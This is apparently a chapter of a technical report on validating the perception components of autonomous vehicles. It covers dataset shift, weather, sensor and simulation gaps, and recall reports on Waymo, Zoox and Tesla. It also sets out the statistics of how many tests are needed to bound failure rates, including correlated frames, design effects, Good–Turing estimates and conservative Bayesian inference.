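Some newer test protocols deliberately test models in places where they were not trained. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trains vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, on Chinese roads alone and tests them on roads in Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and other countries. In another test, it trains them on data from countries that drive on the right and tests them on data from countries that drive on the left. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) benchmarks detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from successive camera images. Its overall score averages the results on all datasets except the one used for training, so a detector cannot raise its score by fitting the training dataset more closely.

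All of these are research networks, most of them trained on a single public dataset. Manufacturers can train on far more varied recordings, so their systems' performance may drop much less on new data. Still, the experiments show that a network can score well on test data from its own dataset and very poorly on other data, so developers have to demonstrate that their test data match the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

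### Labels and object sizes

A detector can score lower on a new dataset partly because the labeling rules differ. One team of annotators may use a single class for all people, while another separates pedestrians from cyclists. A detector that follows the first team's rules then loses points under the second team's, even though it performs no worse on the road.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried to measure this effect. The scores in the table count only the categories that both datasets share. They then replaced each predicted category with the most similar category name in the target dataset, if the two were similar enough, and left the boxes unchanged. The Cityscapes detector's score on BDD100K rose by 0.015, and the BDD100K detector's score on Cityscapes rose by 0.012. These gains recover about 5% of the loss relative to a detector trained on the target dataset in one case and 9% in the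 other, so category names explain little of the loss. The adjustment does not cover differences in how annotators draw boxes, such as whether they include the hidden part of a partly covered pedestrian.

Differences in object size are harder to classify, because they occur both between datasets and between actual roads. Suppose a detector trained on small cars puts a box 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high around a car that measures 4.7 by 1.9 by 1.7 metres. If the small box lies entirely inside the true one, the intersection over union is 9.36 ÷ 15.18 cubic metres, or 0.62. The detection is correct if the required overlap is 0.5, but at 0.7, another common threshold, it counts as both a false alarm and a miss, even though the detector has found the car. Wang and colleagues removed a large part of the loss by adjusting for the difference in average car size.

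For a safety claim, a difference in category names is only a measurement error, but the error in size also occurs on the road. If the small box sits in the middle of the car, the planning software places the car's rear bumper 40 centimetres farther away than it is. Whether that matters depends on the distance the autonomous vehicle keeps, so engineers have to judge the error against the guarantees in the safety contract.

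Other differences remain after such corrections. Overhead maps in *MAGneT-3D* show that the positions of annotated objects relative to the recording vehicle differ between Waymo's dataset, nuScenes, Lyft and ONCE. Roads, traffic and sensor range could all contribute. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that a new environment can make a detector worse at locating objects even where it still recognises them. A single mAP figure does not distinguish location errors from recognition errors. According to the survey, it is rarely clear which part of a detector developers should adapt, or why a method that succeeds in one setting fails in another.

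### Weather and light

Comparisons between datasets cannot isolate the effect of weather if the city, camera and annotators also differ. Adding artificial weather to existing images avoids this problem. In Sahu and Carlan's test on railway images with artificial fog, the scenes and labels stayed the same, so the fog accounts for the whole fall in the network's score.

Foggy Cityscapes applies the same idea to road traffic. Its makers added computed fog, which thickens with distance, to Cityscapes images. In *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a detector on the clear images and measured an mAP of 18.8% on the foggy ones, with a required overlap of 0.5. They then added unlabelled foggy images to the training, along with a second network that learned to tell foggy from clear images by the detector's internal features, and trained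 the detector to make this distinction as difficult as possible. Its score on the foggy test images rose to 27.6%. Because the labelled examples were the same both times, the gain of 8.8 points suggests that at least that much of the original shortfall came from the fog and other differences between the two sets.

Fog added to clear-weather images by computer only approximates real fog. It whitens distant objects but doesn't add droplets on the lens or wet road surfaces, and people in the images walk and drive as they did in clear weather. A detector could do well on such images and badly in real fog, or the reverse.

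The effect of weather on an image also depends on the vehicle. In a letter to Tesla, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). A footnote explains that wipers can deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. A camera behind a wiped windscreen and an exposed camera on the roof can therefore record quite different images of the same shower.

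### Sensors and their mounting

Networks that estimate distance from a single camera are especially sensitive to the recording equipment. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) reports results for such networks using δ1, the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the measured one. δ1 was above 0.98 on KITTI but fell below 0.25 when networks trained on existing datasets were tested on the new recordings. The paper suggests that networks trained on KITTI had learned the road geometry, car motion and camera properties of the recordings made in Karlsruhe.

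Simple geometry shows how this can happen. On a flat road, with a level camera, the distance to the point where an object touches the ground is:

distance = f × h ÷ v

On a flat road, the distance to an object is approximately fh/v, where f is the focal length in pixels, h is the height of the camera above the road, and v is the number of pixels between the horizon and the point where the object touches the road. The image shows v but not h, so a network trained on one vehicle can learn to convert v to distance in a way that is correct only at that vehicle's camera height. If the camera was 1.51 metres above the road in training and is 0.75 metres above it in use, a network that relied on this cue alone would place a pedestrian 10 metres away at about 20 metres.

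*Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports an experiment in which the training and test cameras were at different heights. The training data came from nuScenes, recorded with cars in Boston and Singapore, and the test data came from CODa, recorded with a robot whose camera is 0.75 metres above the ground. Detection performance on CODa was very low. CHARM3R, a method intended to compensate for differences in camera height, improved the results for cars and pedestrians, but they stayed low. The robot's surroundings also differ from those of the cars, so camera height may explain only some of the loss.

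Given the formula, the ROVR result may also have a milder explanation. A network that overestimates every distance by 30% has a δ1 of zero, even if it ranks all objects correctly from near to far. Recalibration could repair that error, whereas a network that confuses near and far objects needs new training. δ1 alone cannot distinguish the two. An uncorrected 30% error is still dangerous for a vehicle that has to brake in time.

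Lidar measures distance directly but has a similar problem. Sensors differ in the number and spacing of their beams, so the same car can produce a dense cloud of points on one and a sparse cloud on another. In *AutoExpert* (2025), the CenterPoint detector, trained on the Argoverse 2 dataset, did very poorly on nuScenes, even though the researchers had unified the data format and object classes. They attribute the poor result to differences between the lidars, which is plausible, but the cities also changed. A cleaner experiment would drive both sensors through the same streets at the same time.

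Methods of adapting detectors have improved since the early comparisons. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports tests of detectors trained on nuScenes and applied to vehicle recordings from another dataset, Pi3DET. Without adaptation, the detectors performed considerably worse. A new adaptation method, Pi3DET-Net, brought one of them to an AP of 64.29% for boxes compared only from above and 54.76% for full three-dimensional boxes, both at a required overlap of 0.7. This closed much of the gap to a detector trained with Pi3DET labels. The second score is lower because it also reflects errors in the boxes' height and vertical position.

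This kind of adaptation generally requires recordings from the new setting, though they don't need labels. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that the resulting scores mix robustness with the benefit of having seen the target data. A developer can count on the improvement only if it can also adapt the fleet's system to such recordings before the fleet enters service. The developer still needs labelled recordings from the new setting to test whether the adaptation worked.

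### Change over time

A test set can become outdated, for example when electric scooters spread. Suppose a component misclassifies 30% of scooter riders. If the share of road users who ride scooters rises from 0.1% to 3%, their contribution to the overall error rate rises from 0.03 to 0.9 percentage points, even though the software has not changed.

If an old test set had no class for scooter riders and its annotators labelled them as pedestrians, a detector that makes the same error is scored as correct. On the road, planning software that predicted movement from the class alone would then expect the rider in the wrong place, because a scooter at 20 km/h covers about 11 metres in two seconds and a person walking at 5 km/h covers less than 3.

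The sensor can change while the traffic stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues mention sensor ageing, which alters the data a network receives from a familiar scene. They argue from principle and do not measure how fast performance declines. They also note that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in the field, to check whether the original risk estimate still holds and to identify new risks as the surroundings change. Manufacturers sometimes make much larger changes on purpose. Tesla, for example, began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Test results from the combined system would be weak evidence of how the cameras perform without radar.

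On 8 May 2025, a person on an e-scooter ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox gives the cause as a possible failure to detect a person lying at certain positions right next to the vehicle when it is stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second. A pedestrian who had fallen in the same place would have been at the same risk, so adding more scooter riders to a test set would have helped only if some of them were on the ground beside the car.

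### Simulated images

Simulation lets developers stage dangerous scenes and obtain exact labels, but the images differ from recordings. Chen and colleagues measured one version of this gap with Sim10k, a set of 10,000 images from the computer game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A detector trained on these images reached an AP of 30.1% for cars on real Cityscapes images. Their adaptation method, which again used unlabelled images from the target dataset, raised this to 39.0%. As with the fog, the gain is a rough lower limit on the loss from the mismatch. The mismatch is partly in content, such as the game's streets and car models, and partly in how the images look.

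In this experiment, the training data were simulated and the test data were real. Developers who test in simulation have the opposite problem, because they score the system on simulated images but the vehicle will operate among real ones. Their score can be too low or too high. Unnatural textures may cause misses that would not occur on the road, while clean images without dirt, noise or reflections may hide misses that would. A low score in simulation is therefore no more reliable an estimate of the rate of misses on the road than a high one.

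Developers can check a simulator by recreating recorded scenes in it and comparing the perception component's errors on each recorded scene and its simulated copy. They need to compare individual scenes because the component could get similar overall scores on the two sets while failing on different scenes. If it fails on the same ones, the developers have some reason to trust the simulator for scenes of that kind. They have much less reason to trust it for the rare and dangerous scenes they could not record, which are the main reason for using a simulator.

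### Recalls and investigations

US manufacturers that find a safety defect in their vehicles file a "Part 573" report with NHTSA. These reports are the most direct official record of what went wrong, but they mostly describe the behaviour of the whole vehicle, which can result from perception, planning or both. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), for instance, describes a robotaxi whose perception component detected possibly impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, but the car only slowed down and kept going.

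Other cases are ambiguous. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which the company attributes to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. Waymo says it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement when the investigation began. If so, the later collisions involved a type of obstacle that Waymo already knew its system needed to handle better.

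Waymo named a perception fault more clearly in its utility-pole recall. On 21 May 2024 one of its cars was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix and hit a wooden pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur if four things were true:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
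2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. No other object nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. The component had evidently detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score, so the error was in the score. A test that checked only whether a box overlapped the pole would have counted the result as correct. Waymo updated the software and the map in the 672 affected vehicles.

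*the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on the Safe Autonomy blog, asks how a low damage score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. Waymo's report lists the cause as "NR" (not reported) and doesn't mention test data. Perhaps the tests included too few poles of this kind, which would violate premise 1. It is equally possible that the tests included plenty of them and nobody checked the damage score, or that engineers saw the low scores and relied on the map to keep the cars away. The four conditions together also make the collision rare, so a proportional test set of moderate size could easily have missed it.

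Waymo's trouble with motorway construction zones is somewhat better evidence about testing because it recurred. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which the company's cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo attributes the defect to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both. By 29 June all 3,871 affected cars had new software meant to help them recognise construction zones and prioritise hazards better.

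Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars again drove into a construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November. The state barred the company from its freeways six days later. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, over closed lanes, and was still developing a remedy.

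By the summer, Waymo knew of the condition and had changed its software to deal with it. The November events therefore suggest that the evaluation of the new software missed some closures that occur in practice, or that Waymo accepted a remaining failure rate that regulators did not. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed correctly. It is also unclear whether the cars failed to recognise the closure in November or recognised it and responded incorrectly.

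NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance feature that leaves a person responsible for the car, comes closest to the question of test data. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 and moved it to a more intensive stage on 18 March 2026, listing nine crashes, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is that the system doesn't detect when glare, dust or similar conditions impair its cameras, and so doesn't warn the driver in time. In additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that an update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

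NHTSA considers the conditions in these findings relatively common, so a proportional test set is less likely to have lacked them altogether. The findings do not show how often Tesla tested in glare or how the system scored. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes that some relevant crashes may have gone unreported as a result. A developer who compared test conditions with field records like these would underestimate how often the system fails in glare, and reweighting the test score would not reveal the error.

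In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If Tesla lacks those figures, it has to provide comparable test or validation data, or explain how it expects performance to differ from performance in clear conditions and give the basis for that expectation. The answers could show whether Tesla had measured performance in these conditions. To judge whether the test data were representative, NHTSA would also need to know how often drivers encounter each condition with the system switched on.

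## How much a given number of tests can show

A test set can match operating conditions perfectly and still be too small. A component that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero, as long as the rate is low enough to make that result plausible. How low depends on the number of tests and on whether they are independent, meaning that the result of one test doesn't change the probability of failure in another.

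### No failures in n tests

Suppose a component fails with probability p on an input drawn at random from the operating distribution. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To find an upper limit for p with 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

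p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A component with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. The 95% describes how reliably the procedure catches such components, not the probability that this particular component's failure rate is below the limit.

A target of one failure in a million inputs therefore requires about 3 million independent tests without a failure. With one failure, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million, and with two, to about 6.3 million. The component also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in 10 million, it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million tests.

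In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to traffic deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

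This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that, to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until 96 deaths had occurred, or about 8.8 billion miles. Less severe events are easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires only about 3.9 million injury-free miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before vehicles go on sale.

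In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) use New York's taxis as their benchmark. The taxis drove about 134 million miles for each crash that killed or seriously injured someone. The required test distance is about three times as long, at 401 million miles. Koopman and Wagner call their figures optimistic because the figures are based on the assumptions that the test drives are representative and that failures are independent.

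Perception developers need to express such targets as numbers of labelled images. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, start from German traffic, where people drive at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident. In their most favourable case, they assume that automated driving has to be ten times safer than human driving, that perception may account for half of the remaining risk, and that one image for every 10 metres is enough. The test then needs 1.5 trillion labelled images without a failure. Labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

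That figure comes from applying a target for fatal accidents directly to single images. Most perception errors don't kill anyone, so a developer who can show how rarely they are fatal could justify a less strict target per image. The developer would then need separate evidence for the steps from an error to a crash, such as the rates that Salay and colleagues multiply in their safety case.

### Why frames count for less than their number

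Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a component that misses a car in one frame will often miss it in the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a KITTI example where a lidar detector lost a car for three time steps and then found it again. They suspect that the detector missed the car because it was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light; both conditions last longer than a fraction of a second.

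The example also shows how much assuming independence can matter on the road. Tracking software combines successive detections to estimate whether each object is still there. Suppose the software gives a 99.9% probability that a car is present, and the detector misses 5% of visible cars. If the software treats misses as independent, three in a row are so unlikely for a real car that the probability falls to 11%. In Motro and Ghosh's alternative model, a car can become temporarily undetectable, and the probability is still 87.5% after the same three misses. They tested this kind of model with three detectors, and tracking improved with each one.

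Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped observations. Suppose n frames come in groups of m, and let r be the correlation between the pass-or-fail results of two frames in the same group. If r is 0, the result for one frame gives no information about the other. If r is 1, all frames in a group pass or fail together. Each result has variance v, so the number of failures in a group has variance

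m × v + m × (m − 1) × r × v = m × v × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For independent frames the variance would be m × v. Grouping multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)r, a factor known as the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision:

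effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

According to *PEM* (2023), the nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, labeled twice per second, which makes about 40,000 frames in groups of 40. With an assumed r of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.5, or 20.5, so a component that passes on all 40,000 frames has passed the equivalent of about 1,950 independent tests.

| Assumed r | Effective number of tests | Approximate upper limit for the failure rate |
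|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 0.0075% |
| 0.1 | 8,160 | 0.037% |
| 0.5 | 1,950 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

When r is 0.5, the limit is about 20 times higher than for independent frames. Labelling the same scenes four times per second instead of twice would hardly help. At the same r, the resulting 80,000 frames would be equivalent to 1,975 independent tests, whereas adding 1,000 scenes would double the effective number of tests.

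Putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out for tests of language models. That paper recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. For the nuScenes example with an r of 0.5, such a model gives a limit of about 0.07%, half the approximate value of 0.15%. But if the component is perfect in most scenes and fails on half of the frames in a few bad ones, r is also about 0.5 and the limit is 0.15%, the same as the approximation. The two models differ only in how failures are spread over the scenes, which a test without failures cannot reveal. The approximation is therefore sensible for a cautious developer.

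Groups of unequal size need more care when failures have occurred and the developer wants a margin of error around the measured rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes the average group size as a reasonable substitute for m. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that this understates the variance when r is positive, because larger groups contain more pairs of correlated results. He replaces the average with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of observations. For 900 scenes of 20 frames and 100 scenes of 220 frames, the average is still 40 frames, but Noonan's value is 130. At an r of 0.5, using his value reduces the effective sample size from 1,950 to about 610.

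### Measuring r on failures

The correlation r concerns only whether failures occur together. It is distinct from the correlation between images, which can be almost identical pixel by pixel when they are consecutive, and from the correlation between the confidence values that a detector attaches to its boxes. The three correlations can be very different.

An example of Noonan's, adapted here to frames, shows the difference. Each frame has a difficulty between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the component fails whenever the difficulty exceeds 0.9. The frames come in pairs. In half of the pairs, both frames have the same difficulty. In the other half, one frame has difficulty x and the other has 1 − x. Across all pairs, the difficulties are uncorrelated. Yet both frames fail in 5% of the pairs, compared with 1% if failures were independent, and the correlation between failures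 is 0.44.

The error can also be in the other direction. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, and the component fails on the hardest 1% of frames, the correlation between failures is only 0.18. Noonan, an independent researcher, measured a real case with a language model that answers questions about paragraphs of text. The model's scores for questions on the same paragraph had a correlation of −0.003. When he recorded only whether a score was among the top 10%, the correlation was 0.064. This value is small and comes from a different field, but it shows that events above a threshold can be dependent even when the scores have almost no correlation.

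A test set therefore has a different effective sample size for each type of failure. For instance, r may be low for false alarms and high for missed pedestrians behind parked cars. Salay and colleagues give the example of errors in locating an oncoming car, which can be independent from frame to frame if rain causes them but recur in every frame if the car's reflective surface does.

Some researchers have estimated this dependence from recorded detections and misses. *PEM* describes running the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on nuScenes. The researchers then counted how often a miss followed another miss and how often a miss followed a detection, separately for each position around the vehicle and each of four levels of occlusion. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

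A developer can calculate r from such counts. Suppose that a miss follows a miss 80% of the time and follows a detection 1% of the time. The correlation between successive frames is the difference, 0.79, and between frames k steps apart it is 0.79^k. Averaged over all pairs in a sequence of 40 frames, r is about 0.17. With one object per sequence, 40,000 frames would then give as much information as about 5,200 independent tests. The true number can be lower, because *PEM*'s chain gives two cars at the same position and level of occlusion the same probabilities, and so does not account for a car that the detector misses throughout a sequence because it is black.

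Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames less than one metre of driving apart are strongly correlated and that frames more than 10 metres apart are hardly correlated. They call this assumption ad hoc, and it is doubtful for failures that depend on the object, such as missing a dark car ahead, because the car stays dark for as long as the vehicle follows it.

Long runs of misses also matter for safety, as in Pai's taxiing example. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations in which a car follows another vehicle. The share of simulations without a collision rose with the detection rate only until the vehicle ahead was detected about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect than the detection rate.

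A test without failures provides no data for estimating r. The developer has to estimate it from an earlier version of the software or from milder errors, which may not behave like the failures in question. The cautious alternative is to set r to 1 and count sequences instead of frames. Even that overstates the evidence if many sequences come from the same drive, or if one weakness affects a whole group of similar scenes.

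### Many rare situations

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, such as a horse on a motorway or a person in a mascot costume, and a vehicle meets each kind once in 10 million kilometres on average. It then meets an unusual situation about once every 1,000 km, or about 1,000 times in a million kilometres of testing. The chance that a particular kind never occurs in that distance is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, so about 9,050 of the 10,000 kinds would remain unseen.

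If the component fails in all these situations, the test will show a high failure rate, with about 1,000 failures. But even if developers repair all 950 observed kinds perfectly, the rate only falls from one failure per 1,000 km to one per 1,105 km. If they then replay the recordings of the same million kilometres, the component passes everywhere. Applying the zero-failure formula to the replay would give an upper limit of 3 failures per million kilometres, while new driving would produce about 905. The formula doesn't apply because the developers changed the software in response to those recordings.

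In practice nobody knows how many kinds exist. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, doesn't require that number:

share of future encounters that will be of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (total number of encounters)

In the example, about 905 kinds occur exactly once in 1,000 encounters, so the estimate of the unseen share is 90.5%, which is correct. If a kind makes up a share q of all encounters, the probability of seeing it exactly once in N encounters is N × q × (1 − q)^(N − 1). Summing this over all kinds and dividing by N gives the estimate's expected value, the sum of q × (1 − q)^(N − 1). This is also the expected share of encounters belonging to kinds that did not appear in N − 1 encounters, which for large N is nearly the same as the unseen share after N.

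Developers can use the estimate to judge whether further driving is still likely to turn up new kinds of situations. If 20 kinds occurred exactly once in 1,000 encounters, about 2% of future encounters would be of a kind not seen before. Someone must first decide which situations count as the same kind. Koopman and Wagner warn that people's sense of what is "almost the same" does not necessarily predict how a machine-learned component responds. If the categories are too broad, few kinds occur only once and the estimated unseen share is too small. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen situations are.

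Koopman and Wagner recommend designing some tests to prove the component wrong instead of waiting for rare events to occur. They suggest deliberately introducing these events, which they call "black swans", for example by feeding corrupted data into the system. This can expose weaknesses much sooner but, like other fault-exposing tests, does not yield a failure rate.

### Testing by scenario or by mile

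Developers can stage difficult situations on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, ask what such tests show about safety on the road. They measure safety by the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it meets in operation. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses.

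If developers draw the test scenarios at random from operation, they can estimate the pfs like any other failure rate. If they choose the scenarios by category, they have to reweight the results by each category's share of operation, as in the lighting example. A scenario is a better unit for counting tests than a frame because it keeps related frames together, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the scenarios in a given dataset are independent.

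Many engineers expect scenario-based testing to find faults faster than driving. Zhao and colleagues examine this expectation with a model borrowed from software testing. In the model, the vehicle has a single fault that causes failures in a share q of operation, and developers repair it completely if any test reveals it. After t randomly drawn tests, the expected failure rate is q × (1 − q)^t. With scenario-based testing, it is q times the probability that no test in any category reveals the fault.

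Whether random testing or testing by category does better depends on where the fault lies. If a fault affects 0.01% of operation, 10,000 random tests have about a 37% chance of missing it. In a second case, operation is divided into 100 categories with 100 tests each, and the fault lies entirely within one category.

| Share of operation in the faulty category | Failure rate within the category | Chance that random tests miss the fault | Chance that scenario tests miss the fault |
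|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 37% | 95% |

Scenario-based testing is much better if the fault is in a rare category, because that category receives far more tests than its share of operation. It is much worse if the fault is in a common category, because most of the tests go to other categories. The model is deliberately simple, with one fault and equal numbers of tests per category, but it is enough to show that neither method is always better.

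Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Repairing one of these would hardly change the failure rate. Random testing tends to find the faults that cause failures most often, and repairing those reduces the rate most.

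### Simulators as a source of more tests

Simulation can supply far more tests than driving. Zhao and colleagues propose a criterion, risk estimation fidelity, for deciding whether simulated results can substitute for road tests. A simulator meets it if, with confidence of at least 1 − α, the failure rate estimated from simulated tests is within a tolerance ε of the rate estimated from road tests.

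In the paper's example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 3.4%. The simulator produces 45 in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.25%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the confidence is 83%, below the required 95%. Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000, with 102 near misses in total, raises the confidence to 91%. The developers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%, just enough to pass.

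Zhao and colleagues then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and calculate a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the failure rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone give an interval of about 1.8% to 5.0% for the failure rate on the road. Additional simulated scenarios do not narrow the road interval unless the developers have independent grounds for trusting the simulator. Zhao and colleagues state that such trust also requires evidence about the physical models and the quality of the simulator's development. They leave the combined calculation to future work.

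The measure is least useful for rare failures. If the true failure rate is one in a million, 500 road scenarios and 2,000 simulated ones will almost certainly contain no failures, so the two estimates will match even if the simulator is poor. A tolerance of 2 percentage points would also be 20,000 times the true rate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem with small samples and note that relative error often matters more in a safety case.

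### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure formula uses only test results, but developers usually know more about a system, such as how its safety functions work and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Before the test, the analyst expresses beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the failure rate meets the target.

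When the data contain few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which analysts often choose for mathematical convenience. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to avoid this choice. The analyst states only beliefs that evidence can support, and the method finds the least favourable result among all priors consistent with those beliefs.

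For autonomous vehicles, they require a degree of confidence g that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the target p. They also require a lower limit on the failure rate, such as the rate of catastrophic mechanical faults that no software could prevent.

If the test shows no failures, the least favourable prior has only two possible failure rates. It assigns the probability g to a rate of exactly ε and the rest to a rate just above p. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the target is met is

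g × (1 − ε)^n ÷ [g × (1 − ε)^n + (1 − g) × (1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − g) ÷ g) ÷ (p − ε)

The table applies this formula to Kalra and Paddock's death rate and to a perception target of one failure in a million inputs. In both cases the engineering goal is 100 times stricter than the target.

| Confidence in the goal before the test | Miles without a death | Independent perception tests without a failure |
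|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 0.75 million |
| Zero-failure formula, no prior | 275 million | 3.0 million |

With a prior confidence of 90%, the required number of tests falls to a quarter of the number needed without a prior. At 50% it is almost unchanged, and at 10% it is higher. At 95% the formula requires no tests, because the analyst has already assumed the conclusion. With CBI, the argument therefore depends less on the number of tests and more on the grounds for g.

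Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing g on simulation, verified safety functions and the record of similar systems. Their best case is a vehicle with a simple backup channel that doesn't use machine learning, so engineers can check the channel by established methods. Much less evidence of this kind is available for a neural network used for perception. Engineers cannot verify it against a complete specification, and the record of earlier networks may be weak evidence about a new one. A claim of 90% confidence that such a network fails at most once in 100 million inputs would itself need strong evidence.

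Failures during the test greatly change the mileage required. With one death, a target of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and 90% confidence in the goal, CBI requires 3.88 billion miles, while an ordinary Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. The CBI figure depends heavily on the lower limit on the failure rate, which has no effect in the zero-failure formula above. Zhao, Salako and colleagues set this limit at 10^−15 per mile. The least favourable prior puts the 90% confidence on that rate, at which even one death would be almost impossible, so a single death removes nearly all of that confidence. With a limit of 10^−12, CBI would require about 2.2 billion miles. Perception components do make errors in tests, so analysts evaluating them would have to justify this limit carefully.

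CBI can also account for changes in software or location. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the target in the table given 90% confidence in the engineering goal, and its developers then release a new version. If they are certain that the new version is at least as safe, they need no further miles. If they are 99% confident, they need about 19 million miles with the new version, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the analysis includes no separate confidence that the new version meets the engineering goal. The same calculation applies to a move to another city.

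These calculations assume that miles or tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends CBI with a second unknown quantity, the probability that a test fails if the one before it failed. This allows the inference to account for failures that persist from one test to the next, but the analyst also has to state and defend a prior confidence that successive tests depend on each other.

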